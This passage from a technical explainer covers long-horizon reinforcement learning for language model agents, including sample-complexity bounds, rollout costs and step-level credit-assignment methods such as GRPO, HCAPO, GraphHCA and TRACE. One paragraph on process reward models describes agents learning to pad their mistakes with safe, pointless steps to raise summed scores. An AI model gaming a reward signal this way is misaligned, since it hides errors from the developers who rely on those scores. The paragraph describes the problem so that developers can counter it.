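episodes, and $T$ does not appear. This is less surprising if one considers that a 1,000-step episode also contains 1,000 observations of how the environment behaves. If the environment follows the same rules at every step, longer episodes bring more data with them, which can make up for the extra accuracy that a longer plan requires.

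The number of states appears in the exponent, however. With ten states and two actions, $(SA)^S$ alone is $20^{10}$, or about ten trillion. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) replaced the exponential dependence on states with a polynomial one. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, improved this further. They measure regret, the total reward that a learner loses over $K$ episodes compared with the best policy, and prove that it is at most about

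$$\sqrt{SAK} + S^8A^3,$$

leaving out constants and some logarithms. The first term matches the regret that no learner can avoid in a contextual bandit. After enough episodes, then, learning over a long horizon needs about as much data as learning over a horizon of one.

The number of episodes needed can be very large. With ten states and two actions, the second term is 800 million. A learner can lose at most 1 per episode, so the limit is uninformative for roughly the first 800 million episodes. The algorithm may do much better than its guarantee, but a developer can't use the guarantee to budget a training run.

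### Why long horizons stay hard in practice

All these results give the number of episodes needed. Li and colleagues point out that the number of steps any algorithm needs still grows at least in proportion to the horizon. If each episode becomes ten times longer and the number of episodes stays the same, the system has to take ten times as many steps.

The results also assume that the environment follows the same rules at every step. If the rules can differ between steps, the learner has $T$ sets of rules to learn, and Zhou and colleagues note that regret generally grows with $\sqrt{T}$. Reaching the same average loss per episode then takes about $T$ times as many episodes. *Nearly Horizon-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the same proportional growth for systems that learn from a fixed set of recordings. Coding roughly meets the assumption, since a compiler treats a program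 the same way at step 5 and step 500. A conversation in which a customer loses patience meets it only if the state includes how patient the customer still is.

The requirement that language model agents clearly fail is a small set of recurring states. A coding assistant's state includes its whole session history, so almost no state occurs twice. The number of states can also grow with the horizon. In the silent lock, every sequence of actions leads to its own state, so $S$ is about $A^T$, and a limit that is polynomial in $S$ becomes exponential in $T$ again. Neural networks handle new states by treating similar states alike, which these theorems don't cover.

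The algorithms in the proofs search untried parts of the task systematically, whereas most deep reinforcement learning explores by trying random variations on what the system already does. In theory, random exploration can need exponentially many episodes, but in practice it solves many long tasks.

### The effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues looked for a property of tasks that explains when random exploration works. They call it the effective horizon, although it is not the discounting measure of the same name. They define it through a simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), which works as follows in a deterministic task:

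1. List every sequence of $k$ actions that the system could take next.
2. For each sequence, run $m$ episodes in which the system takes those $k$ actions and then acts at random until the end.
3. Average the returns, and keep the first action of the sequence with the highest average.
4. Replay the actions kept so far, and repeat the procedure from the state they lead to, until all $T$ actions are settled.

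The algorithm chooses $T$ actions, tests $A^k$ sequences for each, and runs $m$ episodes of $T$ steps for each sequence, so it takes $T^2A^km$ steps. With 50 steps per episode, three possible actions per step, $k=1$ and $m=100$, the total is 750,000 steps. The worst case for a task of that size is about $10^{25}$ steps.

Let $m_k$ be the smallest number of episodes per sequence that gives GORP an even chance of finding the best policy. The effective horizon is the smallest value of

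$$H_k = k + \log_A m_k$$

over all choices of $k$, and GORP then needs $T^2A^H$ steps. If 100 episodes per action are enough in the example, the effective horizon is at most 1 + log₃ 100, or about 5.2, although the task has 50 steps. The cost is exponential in $H$ and only quadratic in $T$.

The definition distinguishes late rewards from rewards that the system rarely finds. Suppose a task has ten steps with two possible actions each, and the system receives one point per correct action at the end. A random player averages 5.5 points after a correct first action and 4.5 after a wrong one, so a few dozen episodes are enough to tell which first action is better, even though all the points arrive at the end. If the system instead receives a reward only when all ten actions are correct, a random player succeeds about once in 512 episodes after a correct first action and never after a wrong one.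 Laidlaw and colleagues show that moving a steady stream of rewards to the end of the episode leaves the effective horizon short, while rewarding only one sequence of actions makes it about as long as the task. For a coding assistant, a final score that counts the tests passed should therefore be easier to learn from than an all-or-nothing score, even if both arrive at step 200.

To see how common short effective horizons are, Laidlaw and colleagues assembled 155 deterministic tasks from standard benchmarks: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen game collection and 33 grid worlds. The tasks last 10 to 200 steps and offer 3 to 18 actions. The researchers used a program to list every state of each task, sometimes tens of millions, so that they could calculate the best policy exactly. They then ran PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that adjusts a policy directly,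 for five million steps on each task.

In 104 of the 155 tasks, the best policy was to pick the action with the highest value if all later actions are random. This is what GORP does with $k=1$ and perfect averages.

| Is acting greedily on the random policy's values optimal? | PPO found the best policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the tasks with this property and 29% of those without it. The 24 failures in the first row show that the property does not guarantee success. The best action can be better than the others by such a small margin that the system needs a huge number of episodes to detect it. The effective horizon accounts for that margin through $m$. Across the tasks PPO solved, the correlation between predicted and actual data needs was 0.81 for the effective horizon and 0.24 for the worst case.

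In the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a road, the effective horizon is at most 10.2, which gives an estimate of about 180 million training steps. PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million, so the estimate is more than a hundred times too high, but the worst-case figure is too high by a factor of about $10^{19}$.

These tasks contain no chance events. In a follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) made the same tasks unpredictable by giving every step a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of them, acting greedily on the random policy's values still earned at least 95% of the best possible return. A version of GORP for such tasks did as well as PPO and DQN, another common algorithm, in 85% of the tasks that both of those solved. It solved none of the tasks where both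 failed.

A developer cannot calculate the effective horizon of a coding task, because that requires a full list of states. The measure also ignores the benefit of generalising between similar states. But its definition suggests looking at how skilled the starting policy is. GORP can finish its test episodes with any policy, including a partly skilled one, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that the measure then helped to predict how much PPO gained from starting with a pre-trained policy. A language model that types random tokens will almost never fix a bug, but if a trained model takes over after the first action and fixes the bug in a third of its attempts, a modest number of rollouts can show which first actions help.

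### The success rate at the start of training

Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that short-term goals suit current training methods better because people can grade the results. A quantitative form of this argument is that the learning signal falls exponentially as the horizon grows. Whether the decline is exponential depends on how often the system makes a fatal mistake.

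Suppose a run succeeds only if the system avoids such a mistake at every step, and the chance of avoiding one is the same at each step. The success rate is then that chance raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Chance of surviving each step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

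In the first row, the exponential claim holds. A system with 99% survival per step succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts at a 1,000-step task. If training compared eight rollouts of that task and scored each against the group's average, all eight would fail in more than 99.9% of groups, and the model would learn nothing from those groups because every rollout would be exactly average. But a system with 99.99% survival per step succeeds at the same task 90% of the time. To keep the success rate constant when the task becomes ten times longer, the system has to make mistakes ten times less often, which is demanding but not an exponential requirement.

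The success rate is not the whole of the signal either. If the survival chance is $q$, a small improvement in $q$ raises the success rate $q^T$ at a rate of

$$\frac{d}{dq}\,q^T = T q^{T-1}.$$

With $q = 0.99$, the rate is 1 for a single step, about 37 for 100 steps and about 0.04 for 1,000 steps. On average, the reward for becoming slightly more reliable grows with task length at first, because the improvement applies at every step. It peaks near $1/(1-q)$ steps, then falls exponentially. The peak is at about 100 steps with $q = 0.99$ and about 10,000 with $q = 0.9999$. A developer can keep tasks near the peak length by training on 100-step tasks until the system is reliable enough for longer ones.

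An agent that breaks a test can often read the error message and repair the damage, but the arithmetic counts every mistake as fatal. *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?* points out that a longer version of a task can even be easier, since it leaves more room for correction. If a system makes a mistake in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten, the rate of fatal mistakes is only 0.1%, and its success rate on 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 37%. The ability to recover from mistakes may therefore matter more for training on long tasks than the ability to avoid them, and tests on short tasks can miss it.

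### Noise in the policy gradient

Even when the system succeeds often enough, a long episode makes it harder to tell which actions led to the success. Most training of language model agents uses policy gradients. The algorithm makes every action in a rollout slightly more likely if the result was above average, and less likely if it was below. Over many rollouts, useful actions become more likely because they occur more often in the successful ones. But each rollout also changes the probabilities of actions that made no difference to the result, which adds noise to training.

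A simplified case shows how this noise grows. Suppose each step offers two actions, the system picks either with a probability of one half, and only one step affects the result. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the algorithm subtracts the average reward of 0.5. A single weight in the network controls the choice at every step. Under the standard update formula, the decisive step pushes this weight by 0.25 in the right direction after every rollout, because rewarding the right action and penalising the wrong one have the same effect. Each of the other steps pushes it by 0.25 in a random direction. These random pushes partly cancel, so with 100 irrelevant steps their sum is typically about 0.25 × √100 = 2.5 in size, ten times the push from the decisive step.

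Averaging over $N$ rollouts shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$. Reducing the noise to the size of the signal takes 100 rollouts when there are 100 irrelevant steps, and 10,000 when there are 10,000. The variance of the estimate and the number of rollouts needed for the same accuracy both grow in proportion to the episode's length. If random rewards arrive throughout the episode, the return also becomes noisier as the episode gets longer, and the variance of the estimate can grow with the square of the length.

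The example exaggerates the interference, because a real network has billions of weights and the irrelevant steps do not all update the same ones. It also assumes that only one step matters, whereas in many tasks a habit such as reading an error message helps at dozens of steps, and each of them reinforces it consistently. Methods that assign credit to individual turns reduce the noise directly. Algorithms that learn values step by step also avoid much of it, but errors in the values can build up along the chain.

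### Cotra's horizon-length assumption

If each update requires running an episode to its outcome, training compute should be roughly proportional to the length of the episode. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used this relation in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 draft report estimating when transformative AI might become affordable. She estimated training compute by multiplying the compute needed to run a model for one second by the number of data points it needs and by the "effective horizon length", which is how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. All else equal, a model that gets useful feedback after an hour takes 3,600 times as much compute to train as one that gets it after a second. Cotra considered horizon lengths from one second to a billion seconds, about 32 years.

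Capable agents would have been too expensive to train if all of their training had required the longer horizons. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that GPT-4 learned from about $10^{13}$ tokens. If each of those tokens had instead been an episode of a million tokens, training would have taken $10^{19}$ tokens.

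Developers avoided this multiplication by teaching models most of what they know through next-token prediction and adding long episodes only at the end. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 could complete half of the tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the figure for Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Developers achieved this without spending their whole training budget on feedback that arrives hours later. Cotra's report allowed for that outcome in its short-horizon scenario, but its medium and long scenarios now seem too pessimistic about the total cost. The assumption that cost grows with the horizon fits the last stage of training better, because developers who train on final results must pay to run every episode in full.

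### What a batch of rollouts costs

If a coding agent works for 50 turns and writes 2,000 tokens in each, a batch of eight rollouts on one task uses 8 × 50 × 2,000 = 800,000 tokens. When each rollout ends in a pass or a fail, the batch yields at most eight bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Eight one-turn rollouts would yield up to the same eight bits from 16,000 tokens, so the longer task needs 50 times as many tokens per bit.

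The real yield is lower unless the agent passes about half the time, because a result that everyone expected carries little information. At a success rate $p$, a rollout yields on average

$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At 10% success, the batch yields about 3.8 bits instead of eight. At 1% it yields about 0.65, or one bit for every 1.2 million tokens.

As the bug-fixing agent in *MCP-Universe RL* trained, its higher success rate doubled the information in each attempt, but its attempts became two and a half times longer. The number of tokens needed per bit of information therefore rose from about 26,000 to about 33,000.

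Compute grows faster than the token count because, in a standard language model, each new token attends to all the earlier ones. A token has on average 1,000 tokens before it in a 2,000-token rollout and 50,000 in a 100,000-token rollout. Making the rollout 50 times longer therefore multiplies the attention work by 2,500, while the rest of the computation grows only 50-fold. If the system doesn't store its intermediate results between turns, it also has to reread the whole history each turn, which adds up to about 2.5 million tokens over the 50 turns. Replacing old history with summaries, as Composer 2 does, limits this growth but risks losing something that matters later.

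Waiting can limit training as much as computation does, because an agent has to finish one turn before it can start the next. If the model writes 2,000 tokens per turn at 50 tokens a second and each tool call takes 20 seconds, a turn takes a minute and a 50-turn rollout takes 50 minutes. If each tool call instead runs a five-minute test suite, the rollout takes nearly five hours. Extra machines can run more rollouts in parallel, but they can't shorten any one of them. Sixty sequential updates, each needing a new batch of rollouts, would take 50 hours with the 20-second tool calls and almost twelve days with the test suite.

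The developer can avoid some of this waiting by updating the model before all the rollouts have finished, but the last ones then come from an outdated version. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) reports that language models are unusually sensitive to this mismatch. Even tiny numerical differences between the software that generates rollouts and the software that learns from them can make training collapse. Older game-playing systems, though, learned well from old recordings.

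Each rollout also needs its own environment, with a separate copy of the project and its tools. A training step with 64 tasks and eight rollouts per task needs 512 environments. At 50 minutes per rollout, that takes about 427 machine-hours. For tasks that involve people or laboratory equipment, the environment can cost far more than the model.

### How much a model learns per token

Pre-training provides far more information per token than reinforcement learning does. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which Ord treats as the most a model can learn per token early in pre-training. Later, when the model can predict most of the text, he estimates that it learns about three bits per token. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit per episode. For reasoning problems with more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, this is under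 0.0001 bits per token. Ord estimates that the hour-and-a-half tasks that o3 could do with a 50% success rate take about a million output tokens, so they would provide under a millionth of a bit per token. The token count is his guess, since the major laboratories don't usually publish the length of their training episodes.

By this measure, the 50-turn coding agent learns at most one bit per 100,000 tokens, which is 300,000 times less information per token than pre-training provides. The gap will widen if developers train on longer projects and grade each one only once, at the end. Ord quotes the technology writer Steve Newman on the extreme case, an agent that manages month-long projects and learns one bit a month.

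Ord also explains why the gap may matter less than it appears. His figures are upper limits, and pre-training may fall further short of its limit than reinforcement learning does. Partial credit can provide more than one bit. A bit about whether the task succeeded is usually more useful to the developer than a bit about the exact wording of an internet comment. His best guess is that reinforcement learning will still produce deep skill in the tasks developers train on, but less of the unplanned breadth that came from pre-training.

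*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* builds on the point about the value of a bit. Reinforcement learning often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance within a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and strong gains can appear after ten. It would be very slow if information per token were all that mattered. The essay argues that this speed is possible because most of the information in pre-training goes toward predicting words that have little to do with the task, whereas a pass-or-fail reward measures only success at it.

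As evidence, the essay compares reinforcement learning with fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts. Fine-tuning provides a signal at every token, and therefore far more bits, yet it works less well in practice. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because policy gradients also use failures, which fine-tuning on successes usually discards. But it shows that more bits from the same kind of rollout do not guarantee faster learning. The essay describes itself as speculative and includes no experiment that separates the two explanations.

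Both sides agree that the few, well-targeted bits of information from reinforcement learning can adjust a model that almost has a skill but can't teach it a language from scratch. Developers therefore often add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns by next-token prediction from examples that resemble the later task. According to the essay, the model then succeeds often enough to earn rewards and has less left to learn from reinforcement learning. The cost of long-horizon training therefore depends largely on how much the model has already learned from cheap, short-horizon training.

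Evidence on how performance scales with compute is weaker. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published results to compare extra training with letting the model write longer answers. He found that reinforcement learning typically needed 10,000 times more training compute to match the gain from 100 times more compute when the model is used. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast.

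Low information per token can't by itself explain the poor returns that Ord reports. If reinforcement learning needed a fixed 10,000 times more compute for every gain, a further hundredfold increase in compute would still help as much as before. Returns shrink if episodes also get longer as training expands. With a hundred times more compute and episodes ten times longer, training can run only ten times as many episodes.

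### Estimating the cost before training

A developer can estimate much of this cost from a trial of a few hundred rollouts with the untrained agent. The trial gives the average length of a rollout, its duration and the success rate. With training that compares rollouts in groups, a group is useful only if it contains both successes and failures. For groups of $n$ rollouts, the chance of this is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

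For the 50-turn agent in groups of eight, a success rate of 1% makes about 8% of groups useful, so each useful group takes about ten million tokens. At 30% success, 94% of groups are useful and each takes about 850,000 tokens. Raising the success rate from 1% to 30% therefore cuts the tokens needed per useful group by a factor of about twelve, whereas halving the number of turns at the same success rate only halves them. If the trial finds no successes, the developer can't tell whether the true rate is one in a thousand or one in a billion, and should first try easier versions of the task or more preparatory training.

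## Assigning credit within long agent runs

A group of rollouts shows which attempts succeeded but not which steps made the difference. The standard way of training agents on final results does not try to find out. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several rollouts of one task, subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward, and applies the result to every token the model wrote in that rollout. For $G$ rollouts with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, all the tokens of rollout $i$ receive the advantage

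$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j.$$

Many developers, including GLM-5's, also divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO saves compute because it compares each rollout with the others in its group, so it needs no second network to estimate values.

### One score for every step

Suppose an agent attempts the same bug four times and succeeds once, so the average reward is 0.25.

| Run | What the agent does | Reward | Advantage of every token |
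|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reads the changelog, reproduces the bug, fixes it | 1 | +0.75 |
| B | Reads the changelog, reproduces the bug, writes the right fix, then overwrites a configuration file | 0 | −0.25 |
| C | Reproduces the bug, edits the wrong function | 0 | −0.25 |
| D | Guesses at a fix without reproducing the bug | 0 | −0.25 |

Run B's only mistake was overwriting the file in its last step, but training discourages the correct fix just as strongly. Adding up the credit across all four runs is no better. Reproducing the bug receives 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 = +0.25, while reading the changelog, which didn't help, receives 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.50.

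These accidents cancel out over many groups, so GRPO's credit is roughly right on average but noisy, and the noise grows with the length of the run. Finer credit mainly helps by letting the agent learn the same thing from fewer rollouts.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment published between January 2024 and July 2026. GRPO works reasonably well when a model writes a single answer, even one of several thousand tokens. But agents take from ten to more than a hundred turns, and in one software-engineering set-up they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Zhang also describes an "echo trap", in which agents trained with one score per run start repeating themselves because the signal is too noisy to separate productive actions from redundant ones.

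### What a step deserves

Ideally, a step's credit would be the change it makes to the chance of success. If a developer somehow knew that chance at every point of run B, the credits might look like this:

| Step in run B | Chance of success afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | |
| Reads the changelog | 0.25 | 0 |
| Reproduces the bug | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| Writes the right fix | 0.90 | +0.40 |
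| Overwrites the configuration file | 0 | −0.90 |

The credits add up to −0.25, the same number that GRPO applied to every step. Run B was slightly worse than average, but it contained two good steps and one very bad one. Most alternatives to GRPO try to estimate the chance of success after each step, and they differ in where the estimate comes from and the resources it requires.

### Learned critics

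A critic is a second network that learns a value function from the rewards the agent earns. PPO normally uses one to calculate a separate advantage for each token, combining the critic's estimates with the final result. Relying more on the critic makes the advantages less noisy, but any error in its estimates then directly affects the credit each token receives.

A critic for a language model is usually another large network, so it takes up a lot of memory. It also has to learn from the same rare rewards as the agent, and a poor critic can apparently be worse than none. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, quote earlier results for two sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played out in text, the model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 54.4% of tasks after PPO with a critic and 72.8% after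 GRPO, which has no critic. The model with 7 billion parameters solved 80.4% after PPO and 77.6% after GRPO, although that gap is smaller than the variation between GRPO training runs.

### Extra rollouts from the middle of a run

A developer can avoid training a critic by returning to an intermediate state, letting the agent finish from there several times, and averaging the rewards. VinePPO does this for mathematical reasoning, and Zhang reports that it outperformed PPO on two mathematics benchmarks.

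This takes a lot of computation in long runs. With eight continuations from each turn of a 50-turn run, the agent completes 400 partial runs averaging 25 turns, which is as much work as 200 full runs, to assign credit within one. The estimates are still rough. If the true chance of success is one half, an average of eight results is typically off by 0.18, and the difference between two such averages by 0.25, which is as much as reproducing the bug was worth in run B. Cutting the error of the difference to 0.05 takes about 200 continuations per state. Developers can reduce the computation by branching at only a few points, as SPO, another method in the survey, does at the boundaries between stages of a solution.

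To branch an agent's run from an intermediate step, the developer has to restore the environment as well as the text, a difficulty mostly absent from mathematical reasoning. Feeding the transcript back into the model does not bring back deleted files or an expired web session. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to measure how much they differ for reasons unrelated to the action being tested.

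If a log leaves out something important, it may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a server was stuck in half of the runs, the log doesn't record which, and the agent restarted it in exactly those runs. Every run succeeded. The restarts may have rescued runs that would have failed, or the stuck server may not have mattered and a restart would have broken the other half. The log is the same in both cases, so no method that uses only the log can tell them apart. This example adapts a proof in the survey. It is therefore worth saving snapshots of the environment if the developer may later want to test what a step did.

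### Process reward models and judges

A process reward model scores each step as the agent takes it. People can provide the training labels, but this is expensive. Math-Shepherd produced them automatically by sampling several continuations after each step and labelling the step correct if enough of them reached the right answer. The developer generates these continuations once, before training the model, which then scores new steps with little compute.

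The agent can learn to exploit these scores. If training adds them up, a long solution that contains an error can beat a short correct one. Five steps scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 total 3.7, while three steps scored 0.9 each total 2.7. The agent then learns to surround its mistakes with safe, pointless steps. PURE, one of the methods Zhang covers, uses the lowest score instead of the sum, which gives 0.1 for the first solution and 0.9 for the second. Rewarding only the change in estimated success also removes the benefit of padding, since a step that doesn't change the estimate gets no reward. Neither remedy helps if the scoring model gives a bad step a high score, which becomes more likely as the agent's behaviour moves away from the behaviour the scoring model was trained on.

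A language model can also act as a judge without special training. Its mistakes are most harmful when the agent makes them too. If the agent calls an outdated library function and the judge scores the call as correct, training reinforces it until the final tests fail. Asking the same judge several times doesn't help, because it repeats the mistake. Zhang treats the scores of critics, process reward models and judges as predictions of what a step contributed until someone checks them against real continuations. A developer can restore a sample of states, run both a highly rated and a poorly rated action from each, and see whether the highly rated actions lead to success more often.

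All of these scores can supplement the final result. A later section covers training on a judge's approval instead of outcomes, which is done for different reasons.

### Credit in hindsight

Hindsight methods start from a finished run and ask how likely an action was, given that the run succeeded. Suppose an agent reproduces the bug in 20% of all its runs from some state, but in 40% of its successful ones. By Bayes' rule,

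$$\frac{P(a \mid s, \text{success})}{P(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)},$$

so the ratio of 2 means that reproducing the bug doubles the chance of success. The difficulty is in estimating the left-hand side, because an agent that writes free text almost never produces exactly the same action twice.

Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, uses the agent's own model to assign credit to each action. It inserts the successful outcome into the prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action the agent took. It divides this probability by the average over the run, multiplies the reward by the resulting ratio, and adds the product to the GRPO advantage. Scoring existing text is much faster than generating new text, so this step took only 8.3% of training time.

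The average over the run is a crude substitute for $P(a \mid s)$. A routine action, such as confirming a purchase, is highly predictable whether or not the model is given the outcome, so its true ratio is close to 1. HCAPO instead divides by an average that includes harder decisions, which gives the routine action extra credit. The method also does little for run B. A failed run has a reward of zero, so multiplying it by any ratio gives zero, and the useful steps get the same credit as the mistake. HCAPO therefore mainly improves how credit is divided within successful runs.

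*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates the right-hand side of the equation instead. If an action always leads to the same next state, the ratio equals the chance of success from that state divided by the chance from the current one. GraphHCA merges identical states from a group of rollouts into a graph and works backwards from the successes and failures. Each state's value is 0.95 times the average value of the states that followed it, so longer routes count for slightly less. The credit for a step is the change in the logarithm of this value.

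Suppose four runs of a household task pass through the same kitchen. Three open the fridge, and two of those succeed. The fourth searches the sink and fails. Without discounting, the chance of success is 1/2 in the kitchen, 2/3 at the fridge and 0 at the sink. Opening the fridge gets a credit of log(4/3), or about +0.29, and searching the sink gets −3.9, because GraphHCA replaces zero with 0.01 to keep the logarithm finite. GraphHCA then standardises the credits among actions taken from the same state, which gives +0.58 and −1.73, and adds them to the advantage of the whole run. In the run that opened the fridge but failed later, GRPO alone would give that step −1, while GraphHCA gives it −0.42, so training still discourages the useful step but less than half as strongly.

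The −1.73 for searching the sink is based on a single run, which may have failed for an unrelated reason. If only one run visits a state, the method gives no step credit there and uses only GRPO. It therefore needs states that recur, as they do in a simulated kitchen with a fixed set of objects. A coding agent's files and session history differ in almost every run, so it would mostly be trained with plain GRPO. Where states do recur, the method adds little training time, as its calculations took 0.062% of each iteration.

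### Progress towards a known answer

In research tasks, the developer often knows the correct answer during training, even though the agent does not. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses this answer to measure the agent's progress. After every tool call, it gives the transcript so far to a frozen copy of the starting model and records the probability that the copy assigns to the correct answer. A search that finds real evidence should raise this probability.

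Let $d_k$ be the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ tool calls, plus a small constant. This is the remaining gap to the answer. The next tool call earns

$$\delta_k = \log \frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

If the gap starts at 4, a search that only lists links leaves it at 4 and scores 0. Opening the right document then cuts the gap to 2 and scores 0.69, and opening a misleading page raises it to 3 and scores −0.41. The total is log(4/3), or about 0.29. It depends only on the first and last gaps, so circling through useless pages cannot increase it.

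The search deserves some of the credit for the document, because the agent could not have opened it otherwise. TRACE therefore spreads credit over a short window, giving each tool call a weighted average of the credits for that call and the next two, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. The search receives about 0.12 instead of 0, even though the misleading page counts against it. Final correctness is a separate and more heavily weighted part of the training signal.

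Unlike GRPO, TRACE also learns from groups in which every run fails. HCAPO and GraphHCA give no step credit in those groups either, because they can only redistribute rewards that some run in the group earned. Learning from all-failure groups could matter a lot on hard tasks, where most groups contain no success.

Too much step credit can lower an agent's score. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard research questions over a fixed collection of documents, Tao and colleagues' method scored 35.6% with Qwen3-4B and a moderate weight on step credit. With the largest weight they tried, it scored 31.1%, close to GRPO's 30.0%. The longest look-ahead window lowered the score to 28.9%, apparently because it gave tool calls credit for later events they had little to do with. These were single training runs, so the small differences may be noise.

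The method works only when the answer is short and the developer knows it in advance. A bug can have many correct fixes, so how well a model predicts one of them is a poor measure of whether the agent is getting closer to another. Tao and colleagues suggest measuring progress by running the code instead, but they have not tested this.

### Mixing run-level and step-level credit

HCAPO, GraphHCA and TRACE all keep the GRPO advantage and add step credit to it. This limits the damage from bad step estimates, but a fixed mixture gives step credit the same weight at every decision. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes GACA, which varies the mixture. Its step credit comes from GiGPO, an earlier method that compares what happened after different actions taken from the same observation. GACA gives step credit more weight when the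 agent's response was surprising, meaning the model had assigned its tokens a low probability. If $c$ is the surprise relative to the run's average, step credit gets a weight of $0.5 + 0.25c$, up to a maximum of 1, and run-level credit gets the rest. For an average decision, $c = 1$ and step credit gets a weight of 0.75.

The reasoning for giving surprising responses extra weight is that they often mark points where the agent could have acted differently, so the choice of action matters more there. In a check on 64 states, repeated sampling led to different actions 18% of the time at the more surprising states and 10% at the less surprising ones. But a model can also be uncertain only about its wording, and then the extra weight is misplaced.

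Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, have the agent name its own important steps. When the context window fills up, the agent writes a summary, much as Composer 2 does, and cites the earlier turns that contained critical evidence. A model rewarded for its own citations could simply cite every turn, so the method checks them against the other rollouts:

- If at least two successful runs and no failed ones cite similar turns, those turns receive extra positive credit.
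- If both successful and failed runs cite them, the extra credit disappears.
- If at least two failed runs and no successful ones cite them, those turns can receive a stronger penalty.

The comparison detects indiscriminate citing, but it can also penalise a good step. If two failed runs open the right document but misread it, and the successful run finds the answer elsewhere, training discourages opening that document even more than GRPO would.

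### How large are the gains?

The table gives success rates or accuracy in per cent, with GRPO and each method on the same model.

| Method | Benchmark | Model | GRPO | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6 | 91.4 |
| HCAPO | WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.1 | 73.8 |
| GraphHCA | ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 73.4 | 96.9 |
| GraphHCA | WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 | 82.4 |
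| TRACE | BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-4B | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| TRACE | BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.4 | 42.6 |
| GACA | ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72.8 | 96.9 |

Some of these gains come largely from comparison with a weak GRPO score. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Tan and colleagues compare HCAPO's 73.8% with a GRPO score of 66.1% copied from an earlier paper. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, GRPO reaches 75.4% with the same model, which is higher than HCAPO's score.

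GACA's gain of 24 points shrinks in a similar way, because its GRPO figure also comes from an earlier paper. In the researchers' own set-up, the agent reached 85.9% with run-level credit alone, 84.6% with step credit alone, 93.1% with the best fixed mixture of the two, and 96.9% with the adaptive mixture. So of the 11 points gained under equal conditions, about seven came from combining the two kinds of credit and about four from adapting the mixture. When the researchers shuffled the surprise scores within each run, success fell to 88.5%, which suggests that it matters which steps get the extra weight. But they trained only one model of each size and reported its best checkpoint, so the exact figures are probably too high.

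TRACE has the more controlled comparison because Tao and colleagues ran the GRPO training themselves, with the same data, tools and rewards. Qwen3-4B scored 7.2% on BrowseComp-Plus before this training. GRPO raised the score by about 23 points and TRACE by about 28, so the final reward alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement. The proportion was almost the same for the larger model.

Yin and colleagues report that Self-Credit beat the strongest competing training method on BrowseComp-Plus by 8.5 points with Qwen3-8B and 5.6 with Qwen3-32B. GRPO was among the competitors, so the gain over it was at least as large. However, the test had only 83 questions, so a gain of 5.6 points amounts to fewer than five questions.

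Results on one kind of task may not carry over to another. On ALFWorld, GiGPO reached 90.8% with the 7B model, close to HCAPO and far above GRPO. But on BrowseComp-Plus it did worse than GRPO with both models, scoring 27.7% against 30.0% with the smaller one. A likely reason is that ALFWorld agents keep returning to the same few situations, while research agents rarely see the same page twice after the same search, so GiGPO has little to compare.

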